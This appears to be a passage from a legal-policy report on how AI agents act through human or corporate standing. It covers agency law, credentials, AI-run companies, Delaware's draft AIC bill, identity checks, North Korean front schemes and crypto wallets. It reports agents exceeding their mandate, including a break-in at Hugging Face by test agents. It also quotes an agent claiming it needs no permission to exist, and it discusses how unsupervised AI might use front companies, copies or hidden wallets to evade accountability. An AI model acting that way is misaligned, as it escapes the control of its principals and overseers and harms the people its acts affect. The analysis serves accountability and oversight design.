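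Zhang and Xu analyse what happens when one side controls the decision. In a simplified, hypothetical example, a user and an AI firm could spend $100,000 adapting an agent to a platform and gain $150,000 from using it there. If the platform can block the agent once they have spent the money, it can demand half the gains for leaving the agent alone. They would keep only $75,000, less than they spent, so they never start. Economists call this hold-up.

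Forbidding the platform to refuse would solve the problem, since the user and the firm would keep the full $150,000. But suppose the agent also costs the platform and its other customers $60,000 in fraud and congestion. The project would then go ahead despite an overall loss of $10,000. Safeguards costing $20,000 might cut the $60,000 harm to $10,000, turning the overall loss into a gain of $20,000. But the user and the firm have little reason to pay for safeguards unless access depends on them.

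For this reason, *Delegation Rights* proposes requiring platforms to admit agents that meet verifiable standards and letting them refuse the rest. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, this does better than giving either side full control, but they offer the simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. They also doubt that one rule suits every platform. A shopping agent mostly handles its user's own business, but an agent inside a messaging account, as in a Chinese dispute over the Doubao assistant and WeChat, also reads messages from people who never agreed to it.

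### Credentials for AI agents

A wholesaler that wants to admit only some AI agents must be able to tell whom each one represents. A password proves only that the sender has it. Several proposals would give each agent a credential, a digital record of whom it represents, what it may do and when its authority ends. The other side's software could check this record.

OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one online service act in another, can issue digital tokens that cover only certain actions and that the account holder can cancel. Zhang and Xu point out that these tokens make delegation precise and revocable but do not oblige a platform to accept it.

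Blycha and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in November 2026, which they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. It would work in roughly this order:

1. An independent registry records the AI agent as a legal object and links it to at least one identified legal person.
2. A "smart legal instrument", which is a legal document that software can evaluate, sets out the agent's authority. Cryptography ties it to the agent.
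3. When the agent tries to act, software checks the act against the instrument and, where the instrument provides for it, against the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment.
4. Revocation ends the authority, a function that Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

In the bakery's case, such a check could compare the $12,000 order with the $2,000 limit and stop the order before any contract existed. If an order did get through, a wholesaler that could see the limit in the agent's credentials would have trouble relying on apparent authority, because it could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to exceed the limit.

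AULA is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and a formal threat model among its open questions. They also list participants outside the framework among its limits. They want organisations to admit only registered agents, but the scheme would do little to restrain agents until many organisations did so, because an unregistered agent could buy its flour from a wholesaler that does not require registration. Widespread credentials would also make it easier for AI agents to act, since sellers that now turn away all software could safely accept some of it.

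### How far borrowed standing reaches

In ordinary US commerce, AI systems have been able to borrow the standing of a person or company since about 2000, contrary to the sceptics' premise. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder assigns market research, product design and the pitch to investors to a team of AI agents. To do this work, the agents might sign a contract for data, negotiate a patent licence or sue a supplier that failed to deliver. Kolt calls such agents "consumers of law" because they use contracts and courts to pursue their tasks. Under current law, though, the contracts would bind the start-up, and the start-up would have to bring the lawsuit.

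A company can lend its standing to many AI agents at once, with no delay. The bakery could run a thousand copies of its agent tomorrow, and each could place orders in the company's name without an interview, a work permit or a credit history of its own. This is one reason to worry less that institutions will slow AI systems down, at least where a company already has the accounts and contracts the work requires.

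However, the copies cannot do more than the bakery can. They share one bank balance and one credit rating, and they may not buy a controlled chemical if the bakery may not. Some acts also require a particular human. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* lets a notary sign electronically, but the notary must still be the one who signs. The E-SIGN Act's general rule excludes wills, adoption and divorce. Many professions reserve certain work for licensed humans, who may approve what an AI system has drafted.

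The arrangement also leaves a name on every transaction, so an injured party usually has someone to pursue. In practice, this works less well. Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap", which widens when agents from several organisations work together and it is hard to establish whose agent did what. They also believe that most organisations use AI agents that management never approved. An employee who connects an agent to the company's purchasing account lets it use the company's standing without the company's permission.

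An AI system can sometimes use a principal's standing even for an act that no principal wants, because an act can bind a principal without the principal approving it specifically.

### Agents that exceed their mandate

If the bakery has to pay for 400 sacks, its agent has changed the bakery's legal position against the bakery's express instructions. Like Makinson's priest, the agent had the power to do this but not the permission. An instruction alone is therefore weak protection, and a card that declines payments over $2,000 would be safer.

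In many cases it will be less obvious than in this one that an agent has exceeded its authority. An agent instructed to "keep the bakery in stock" cannot tell from those words whether it may switch suppliers or sign up for a year of deliveries. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer science and law both have ways to handle incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders who deal with an agent.

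In an article on agency law, Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways of keeping human agents in line, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might also fail with AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Speed alone can make a limit on each order ineffective. If the bakery's agent malfunctioned on a Friday evening and placed a $2,000 order every ten minutes, then by Monday morning, 60 hours later, it would have placed 360 orders worth $720,000, all within the limit. A cap of $5,000 a week would have stopped it after two orders. The protection that revocation gives therefore depends on how fast losses grow and how soon someone notices them.

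Some excesses involve no contract, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over that incident and other alleged cyberattacks, accusing it of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

### Agents that outlive their principal

A different problem arises when software keeps running after its principal is gone. Under US agency law, the death of a human principal ends a human agent's actual authority once the agent learns of it. It is unclear how this rule would apply to a program, which the law does not treat as an agent. The electronic-agent statutes do not address the case directly, but their logic suggests that an order needs a person to bind. When a sole trader dies, that person might be her estate, since the model law's definition of a person includes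 estates. If a company has dissolved without a successor, there may be no one for the order to bind.

The agent could still act for a while. Its login and card would work until someone cancelled them, much as the insolvent broker's goods stayed in the shop after the broker lost the power to sell them. Sellers would ship flour as long as the payments cleared. Sooner or later, the card would expire or the bank would ask a question that only the account holder could answer. Credentials that expired unless a living principal renewed them would shorten this period.

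The death of the bakery's founder would not have the same effect, because the principal is the company, which does not end when its founder dies. An AI agent can use a company's standing for as long as the company exists and those who control it allow this.

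## Companies run by software

An AI agent would come close to having its own standing if it could run a company that no human controlled. The law would still treat the software as an object, but its outputs would count as the decisions of the company, which is a legal person.

### The personless corporation

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described such a company in his 1986 book *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. His "personless corporation" buys back its own shares until it has no outside shareholders, then replaces its managers and workers with computers. Nobody owns it or works for it, but it carries on its business. Dan-Cohen intended this thought experiment to show that an organisation is more than the people in it, so arguments about the rights of individuals do not automatically apply to organisations.

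In 1992 Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, a role that involves managing property for someone else's benefit. He imagined a human trustee who first takes advice from the system, then routinely approves what it decides, until someone setting up a trust sees no reason to pay for the human. One objection was that an AI system could not compensate people for its mistakes. Solum answered that it might be insured. Another objection was that it would lack the judgement to handle situations the trust's founder had not foreseen. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) considers Solum's article influential but of little practical help because it predates modern machine learning.

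Shawn Bayern, a law professor, supplied a practical method in articles published from 2014. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners, called members, are normally not liable for its debts. The construction has four steps:

1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The human adopts an operating agreement, which is the LLC's internal rulebook.
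3. The agreement commits the LLC to act as a particular piece of software determines.
4. The human withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The third step matters most because the operating agreement makes the program's output count, in Searle's terms, as the company's decision. The program can then rely on the company's rights and needs none of its own.

The fourth step is the most disputed. Under a model LLC act that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change, because it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement may not change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts would be unlikely to accept a company without members, since the rest of the statute is written on the assumption that members exist. Bayern also suggested a variant in which two LLCs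 own each other, so that each has a member, but a sceptical judge could object on the same grounds.

This dispute may matter less than it seems, because a human could remain the member and never interfere. Everyday business would be much the same, except that the human could close the company at any time.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed in 2017 that Bayern's method worked but considered it dangerous. He argued that software could lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries, and that governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they register. He thought such companies would be most successful in crime, because software cannot go to prison. He also expected reform to be difficult, because a company can move its registration to a more permissive state and states compete for the fees. Brensing reports that later rules on disclosing beneficial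 owners have addressed part of LoPucki's concern.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay were more optimistic in a 2023 essay in *Science*, arguing that putting AI systems into a legal form would give courts an entity to hold responsible when something went wrong. Nay later founded Norm Ai, which now leads the partnership developing Delaware's plan for AI-run companies.

### Manfred

In May 2026 the developer of an AI agent called Manfred announced that the agent had formed its own company. According to da Costa, in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, Justice Conder of the ClawBank project said that, to ClawBank's knowledge, no AI agent had done this before. Manfred reportedly filed the incorporation papers, obtained a business registration and set up a digital wallet. Manfred's X account also announced a federal tax number and an insured bank account, and added, "I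 do not need permission to exist." The agent could already process payments in several cryptocurrencies, and its developers planned to add full trading by the end of the month.

Nearly all of this account comes from the project itself, which had an interest in making the event sound historic. Da Costa does not name anyone as the company's owner, signatory or guarantor. Somebody probably filled at least one of those roles, because an application for a US tax number normally has to name a responsible human and banks run their own identity checks. If so, Manfred did the paperwork but relied on a human's standing for it to be accepted.

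Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had earlier told the state's AI commission that an AI agent might raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, GovTech reported. Her remark is compatible with the Manfred story if a human provided the human involvement the rules require, and with Bayern's construction, in which a human forms the company before software takes over.

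### Delaware's draft bill

More than two million companies are legally based in Delaware, and their taxes and fees provide about a third of the state's revenue. After the legislature passed a resolution on the subject, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) formed a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can relax some rules. The resulting draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), dated June 2, 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. Several states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but Delaware's plan is unusual in naming AI agents as managers, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

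In *Agents, Inc*, the legal scholar Werbach argues that before the law can deal with AI agents, there must be ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused a harm and establish who authorised an act. Where money or serious risk is involved, there must also be some assurance that funds exist. The draft addresses each requirement, though some more strongly than others.

Every AIC must have exactly one member, and it dissolves if it has none, which rules out Bayern's fourth step. The draft's general definition allows the member to be a person or an entity, as press accounts report. During the trial, however, only an entity organised under Delaware law may apply, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. The member must also give the name of a human representative to the AIC's registered agent, the firm that receives legal papers for it.

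**Capital.** The AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would set the minimum. The member must put in enough money at the start and add more when necessary.

The AI agent must record every action in a signed log, and the member must keep the trial's business records for at least two years after it ends. Courts would presume that the agent knew anything it could derive from its training and intended whatever an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. Without such rules, a claimant who had to prove knowledge or intent might be unable to win against a company managed by software.

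The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, says the plan would make a contract binding only if the agent's compliance system can prove the agent acted within its authority. The June draft contains no such rule. It makes the AI agent a legal agent of the AIC and leaves the rest to general principles of law, which probably include apparent authority. Someone contracting with the agent would therefore be better protected than under the rule the newsletter describes, and the AIC would bear more of the risk when its agent exceeded instructions.

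**Disclosure.** Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must identify its member, give its registration number and explain the liability protection. It must also give the test's expected end date, explain where to send complaints and state that Delaware is not recommending what the AIC offers. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. Read literally, that definition would bar an AIC from selling to individual consumers during the test.

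An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The member can request exemptions from particular Delaware rules, including licensing requirements, though the agency in charge of a rule can refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws would apply in full. A reporter for Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He did not rule it out but said he did not think a company would do that in the real world.

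The Secretary of State could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the rules or was about to. The member could appeal to a committee that the Secretary chairs, but the draft bars any further appeal to the courts. This makes an AIC's standing much easier to revoke than an ordinary company's.

Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it began, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

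Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name, so the AI agent would have less power than some of the plan's supporters suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, and Zeberkiewicz mentioned filing lawsuits as something an agent might do.

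| Act | Who may perform it under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Form the AIC | The member, after the committee approves |
| Run the business and sign contracts | The AI agent |
| Change the AIC's stated purpose | The member |
| Pay profits to the member | The AI agent or the member |
| Sue in the AIC's name | The member |
| Replace the AI agent | The member |
| Close the AIC | The member, the Secretary of State or a court |

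An AI agent would have no legal means of keeping an AIC going against its member's wishes. The AIC therefore lets a member delegate very broad authority to software while limiting what the member can lose. Once the law was in force, the wait for this kind of standing would be short, because the committee would normally have to decide on an application within 30 days, which it could extend by another 30.

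### Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the main attraction for a business would be the liability shield. The member would not be responsible for the AIC's debts merely because it was the member. It would lose that protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

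Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the business-law scholar Ann Lipton has questioned whether the entity would provide the intended protection. The draft gives at least two reasons to share her doubt: limited liability covers a company's debts, and the draft preserves other laws that make a member liable for its own conduct. A member that carelessly deployed an agent it knew to be faulty could still face a claim for doing so.

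The other reason is the duty to add capital. Suppose the Secretary sets the minimum at $100,000, and an AIC has assets of $300,000 and debts of $50,000. Its agent then damages a customer's systems, and a court awards the customer $2 million. The AIC's liabilities are now $2.05 million, so it needs assets of more than $2.15 million to count as adequately capitalised. The member would have to contribute over $1.85 million, and the draft lets creditors enforce that duty. In an ordinary LLC, the creditors would usually have only the $300,000 to share.

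The drafters probably did not intend this, because it would defeat the purpose of the shield. A court might hold that the duty to add capital does not extend to paying off a large judgment. The shield would then be strong, which would support the complaint Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, made to the Financial Times that the protection looked excessively generous and poorly justified. How much an AIC's victims could recover depends largely on which reading prevails, and the legislature could settle the question by adding a sentence to the law.

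On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Industry involvement is a fair subject for questions because the official who would run the programme and the head of the firm leading its development co-wrote the public case for it, as Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC*.

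The governor's office was reviewing the letter in late October. On November 19, Quinn reported that the bill was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. An AI agent therefore cannot manage a Delaware AIC yet.

### Copies

Because software is easy to copy, some people worry that AI-run companies could multiply to escape liability. For example, an owner could divide a risky business among many small companies, so that each victim could claim against only one of them.

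Business owners have long limited their liability by splitting one business into many companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who held shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court ruled that this structure was not enough by itself to make him personally liable. AI agents would make such splitting cheaper, because each company would no longer need a human manager. If a company with $2 million became twenty companies with $100,000 each, a victim with a $2 million claim might recover only a twentieth of it, even though the companies together had enough to pay in full.

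However, the number of companies cannot grow as fast as the number of copies. Copying an agent may take seconds, while a new AIC would require an application, a fee, a $1,000 annual tax and its own capital. The draft also prohibits an AIC from being the member of another AIC. It does not limit how many AICs one member may own, so splitting a business among several would be attractive if the Secretary set a low minimum capital.

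Another version of the worry is that after a company loses in court, its software could carry on the same business under a new company, leaving the old one with only the debt. Courts can already undo some transfers that a debtor makes to avoid paying, and can sometimes hold a successor company responsible. But these rules developed for businesses whose value lay in things like trucks, inventory and premises, which cannot be in two companies at once. An owner could copy an AI agent without taking anything away from the old company, and a creditor might struggle to show what the new company had received.

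Copies also weaken dissolution as a remedy. If the same AI agent manages 50 companies and one loses its registration because of a fault in the agent, the copies managing the other 49 may have the same fault, and closing the first company would not correct it. Delaware's applicants would have to swear that they can terminate their own agents, but that helps only with the copies they control. A regulator would need something more like a product recall, aimed at the software wherever it is in use. To decide which company is liable, the regulator would also have to know which copy acted. The signed records could establish this if each copy had its own signature.

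An owner who wanted to keep the profits and avoid the losses would have enough reason to do this, even if the AI system had no desire to escape liability.

### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

By contrast, Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, along with such things as animals and bodies of water. These laws would do little to stop an AIC, because the legal person is the company and the software only manages it.

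Bills introduced in Ohio and Missouri in 2025 would deny AI systems personhood and also bar them from owning property or serving as company officers, directors or managers. The ban on managing would prevent an AI agent from holding the role that Delaware wants to create. A human manager might still be able to approve whatever an AI agent recommended, but would then be answerable for the result.

A state's ban might also apply only to companies formed in that state. American courts generally decide questions about a company's internal management under the law of the state where it was formed. If Delaware authorised AICs, a business in Ohio might be able to form one there and deal with Ohio customers, though an Ohio court might not respect the liability shield. LoPucki's concern about states competing for registrations applies here. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would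 be "a huge benefit" to Delaware's revenues.

Delaware does not accept AI systems in every role. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists a Delaware act, in force since April 23, 2026, that bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding a nurse's or physician's licence. Money can usually compensate someone harmed by a bad contract, but less often a harmed patient, so the state's two positions conflict less than they first appear to.

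On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue nearly the reverse, that a legal identity makes an AI agent's conduct visible and provides an entity that can be made to pay damages. The same draft offers support for both views. Its disclosure rules would tell a customer who the responsible member is, which is more than many people who deal with AI agents know today. But if the liability shield holds, the member may not have to pay, so knowing who was responsible would be of limited use.

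### Whether a company always needs humans

Alexander and colleagues describe a company as a bundle of rights and duties that connects people who already exist. They apply the same analysis to rivers that have legal personhood, where the legal person is an organisation that exists in relation to a group of humans and has rights and duties concerning the river. If they are right, a company with no humans would be odd and perhaps would not be a company.

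This describes existing practice well but does not show that software could never act for a company. Legislation determines who may do so. Directors of a Delaware corporation must be natural persons, and a British company must have at least one human director, but an American LLC can usually have another company as its manager. Legislators could extend the role to AI agents, as the Delaware draft would, and the agents' signatures would then count. Dan-Cohen's example also suggests that a company's property and debts need not disappear when the last human leaves, although a statute may require the company to wind up.

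An AI system that ran a company would still be unable to do some things. Patent authorities in the United States, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and the European Union rejected applications naming an AI system called DABUS as an inventor, because an inventor must be a natural person. Forming a company would not have helped, since a company is not a natural person. In US federal courts, a company can appear only through a licensed lawyer. An AI-run company could hire one, but the lawyer could decline the work or ask who was giving the instructions.

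A company without humans would also have trouble with unexpected events. If its software failed, nobody would have the authority to replace it. To avoid this, Brensing proposes that a human-controlled holding company own each company run by an AI system. The humans could then correct the system or close the company. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development. Delaware's drafters similarly required each AIC to have a member. If an AIC lost its AI agent, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

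## Identity checks, bank accounts and front companies

A company can do little business without a bank account, whether a person or an AI system manages it. Banks, registries and platforms use identity checks to establish who their customers are, and a bank runs these checks before it opens an account. Some people try to defeat them with a front company, which hides its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company or its account. An AI system with no principal might try the same. Whether that would work depends on how firmly the financial system ties each account to a human, and on how long a front lasts before someone exposes it.

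### What a bank must establish

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a US bank must obtain the bakery's name, a physical address and a taxpayer number before opening the company's first account. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify these details, for example from certified articles of incorporation. An individual customer must also give a date of birth, and the bank may ask for a passport or driving licence. The bank's procedures must let it form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". They must also cover when to refuse or close an account and when to report suspicious activity to the government.

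A separate rule requires the bank to identify one individual who controls the company and every individual who owns at least 25% of it. If no one owns that much, the bank must still identify a human in control. At most four people can each own a quarter, so the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, puts the total at between one and five people per company.

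These identity checks affect the companies that software might run. If Bayern's LLC without members applied for an account, the bank would find no owner but would still have to identify a human who controls the company. An AI agent would manage a Delaware AIC, but the bank would probably have to name somebody at the member company as the person in control.

Much of this relies on the applicant's word. The NCUA's guidance for credit unions, *Beneficial Ownership Requirements*, lets an institution take the owners' details from a form that the person opening the account certifies as accurate to the best of their knowledge. In February 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, also stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners each time it opened another account. Banks must now do so when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information,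 and when their own risk procedures call for it, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026). A bank may therefore take longer to notice that control of a company has changed hands.

The US tax agency, the IRS, requires anyone applying for a company's tax number to name a "responsible party", generally the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. This must be an individual with a personal tax number, though the agency has a separate procedure for some foreign applicants. One company cannot use its number to obtain a number for another, so a chain of companies still needs a human. The IRS also bars nominees, meaning stand-ins with little or no control over the company's assets, and requires companies to report any change of responsible party within 60 days.

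Together, these rules put at least one human name on nearly every US company that banks and pays tax, but they do not guarantee that the human makes the decisions. A person who controlled a company but followed an AI system's advice on everything would meet both the bank's and the IRS's requirements without lying.

### How often sellers of companies asked for identification

Rules like these work only if people apply them. International standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, so in practice corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for other people, must collect proof of identity. Around 2011, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms did so, as they describe in *Global Shell Games*.

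The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost, and nearly all asked which identity documents the provider needed, but the researchers never bought a company. They assigned different versions of the email at random to compare how providers treated an ordinary customer with how they treated one who looked like a corruption or terrorism risk.

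Providers failed to ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo document, in 48% of their replies, including 22% in which they asked for no identification at all. Many emails got no reply, so the rates per email are lower. About 8% of emails in the international sample and 9% in a separate US sample led to an offer of a company with no documents required.

The ranking of countries surprised the researchers. Providers made offers without requiring identification in response to about 4% of emails to tax havens, 8% of those to developing countries and 13% of those to rich countries. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer, while Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States ranked near the bottom. Among US providers that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, and only 10 of the 1,722 in the US sample met the full international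 standard. Poor countries did better than rich ones, which suggests that the rules are not especially expensive to enforce.

Providers also paid little attention to risk. In the international sample, the rate of offers without identification was 8.7% for an ordinary customer and 8.9% for one who posed an obvious corruption risk. It fell to 5.4% for a customer with signs of links to terrorism. Reminding providers of the international rules made no difference, but mentioning enforcement by the IRS cut the US rate from 11.1% to 7.6%.

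Most of the providers that stayed silent were not doing so to turn away suspicious customers. When Findley and his co-authors sent them a harmless message asking whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that too. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in rich countries complied less.

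A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that providers offered a company without requiring identification in 10% of approaches, up from 8.7% in the first round, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so the small rise may not reflect a real change. But governments had tightened the rules over the intervening decade, and the results give no sign that this worked.

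The study matters for AI systems mainly because all contact with the providers was by email. Providers who asked for documents checked only the documents, and those who did not ask could not tell whether they were writing to a human. An offer by email is still several steps short of a working business, because the company would have to be formed and then pass a bank's checks.

### Registers of owners

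Governments have also tried to record owners centrally, so that investigators don't have to depend on providers or banks. The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from January 2024 a rule under the Act required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues report in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that an interim rule in March 2025 exempted every company formed in the United States. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, fewer than one in a thousand of the original total.

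On August 11, 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule that makes the reporting exemption for American companies permanent. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their non-American owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare millions of law-abiding business owners a burden without compromising national security.

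How much investigators have lost is debatable. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found that registers of this kind relied on owners to declare themselves and did not ask for proof. At the time, the British register listed a Mr XXXXXX, and a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven". Britain began to require identity verification in November 2025. Even a weak register, though, gives investigators a name to start from and makes lying about ownership an offence. The bank and the IRS are now the main places where a federal rule ties an ordinary US company to a human. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN also has to revise the bank rule, so that link may change as well.

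### Workers under borrowed names

North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers to take remote jobs at foreign companies under false, stolen or borrowed identities, and their pay helps fund its government. Like an AI system without a principal, these workers can do the job, but no US employer would knowingly hire them. Their cases are the best available evidence of what fronts can achieve.

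The table covers prosecutions that the Justice Department and the IRS have announced since July 2025. The last row describes allegations that no court has yet tested.

| Case | US employers | Money earned | Helpers in the US | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2025 | 309 | Over $17 million | One sentenced | 102 months in prison |
| Georgia, 2025 | Not given separately | About $1.3 million | Three | Guilty pleas |
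| New Jersey, 2026 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Six | 108 and 92 months for two of them |
| Tennessee and Florida, 2026 (separate cases) | Nearly 70 in total | Over $1.2 million | Two sentenced | 18 months each |
| October 2026 indictment | About 70 | Over $3 million | Two arrested | Charges pending |

The fronts worked well for a long time. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the New Jersey group ran from about 2021 until October 2024, used the identities of more than 80 Americans and placed workers at many Fortune 500 companies. Its shell companies had no employees or operations, yet their accounts took in millions of dollars. The Tennessee scheme lasted about a year, and prosecutors say the one in the latest indictment lasted seven. Employers with stricter checks did better. The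 IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that attempts in the Arizona case to get jobs at two federal agencies mostly failed.

The schemes paid their helpers little. In the New Jersey case, six helpers shared nearly $700,000, about 14% of what the scheme earned for North Korea. According to figures in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, the Tennessee helper received $15,100 of more than $250,000, or 6%. Two of the three Georgia helpers made less than $5,000 each.

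But every scheme needed helpers, and those helpers led investigators to the schemes. A search of the Arizona woman's home in October 2023 exposed dozens of jobs, because it turned up more than 90 laptops with notes matching machines to employers and borrowed names. After the Arizona sentencing, an assistant director of the FBI said that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 sites in 16 states. In September 2026 investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

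That remark fits the cases that reached court, which include only schemes that were caught. The schemes in the table earned about $28 million over several years. US agencies estimated in 2022 that North Korea's IT workers bring in hundreds of millions of dollars every year, some of it from employers outside the United States, so prosecutors have probably dealt with only a small part of the business. The schemes also came to light too late to recover much money, since the 29 accounts the FBI seized in the New Jersey investigation held only tens of thousands of dollars.

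Stricter checks seem to have made the schemes depend on more people. Greig describes an October 2026 notice in which the FBI warns that North Korean workers now pay Americans for a wider range of services and pass whole jobs to freelancers in South Asia and West Africa.

The comparison with AI systems is imperfect. An AI system could do the remote work itself, in many copies at once, and would not need a salary. But North Korea has recruiters, money and a territory that US police cannot enter. Eight of the defendants in the New Jersey case are still at large. An AI system acting alone would start without recruiters, money or such a territory, and police could probably reach the computers it ran on.

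### Wallets without names

Cryptocurrency appears to offer a way to avoid banks altogether. A wallet is a pair of linked numbers, called keys, which software can generate without anyone's permission. Whoever holds the private key can move the coins, so an AI system with the technical ability can use a wallet without the standing that a bank account requires. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) consider this route particularly dangerous because cryptocurrencies lack a significant barrier to entry, an identity layer, reversible transactions and oversight. They suggest that an AI system shut out of ordinary finance could earn money in the informal economy and keep it in hidden wallets.

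An AI system could use cryptocurrency to pay for digital services or freelance work if the seller accepted it and did not ask who was paying. Land, vehicles and long leases need a legal person to hold them, whatever the means of payment. Converting cryptocurrency to dollars normally requires identification too, because US exchanges generally have to identify their customers and the dollars have to arrive in somebody's bank account. Financial institutions must also verify the identity of anyone presenting a cash transaction large enough to report, under *Identification required* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

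North Korea's experience suggests that converting cryptocurrency is difficult without people. The state has its own hackers and banks, but it still used outsiders whom investigators could name. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of handling about $3.5 million each in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company.

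Hadfield and colleagues also overstate how hard cryptocurrency is to control. Many payments use stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for ordinary money, and the company can often freeze them. In March 2025 the FBI seized more than $15 million in one such coin from North Korean hackers. But the hackers had stolen about $382 million in four thefts in 2023, so the FBI recovered roughly 4% of the total, more than a year later.

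### The August 2026 workshop

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu wrote up a workshop held on August 8 and 9, 2026, at which 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry discussed how to make AI agents accountable. The main proposal, like Blycha and colleagues' AULA scheme, relies on a registry that links each agent to a legal person. Each agent would carry an identifier that works like a car's number plate. It would mean little to a passer-by, but an injured party could ask the registry to trace it. Requirements would be stricter for riskier acts, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological material.

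The proposals for payments include compliance checks before an agent may transact, limits on the kinds of transaction it may make, and procedures for freezing accounts connected to rogue agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that very tight limits could push agents towards less regulated systems. They also think extending identity checks across the whole economy would be onerous. For cryptocurrency, they suggest that developers start by training agents to refuse to use it without explicit human instruction.

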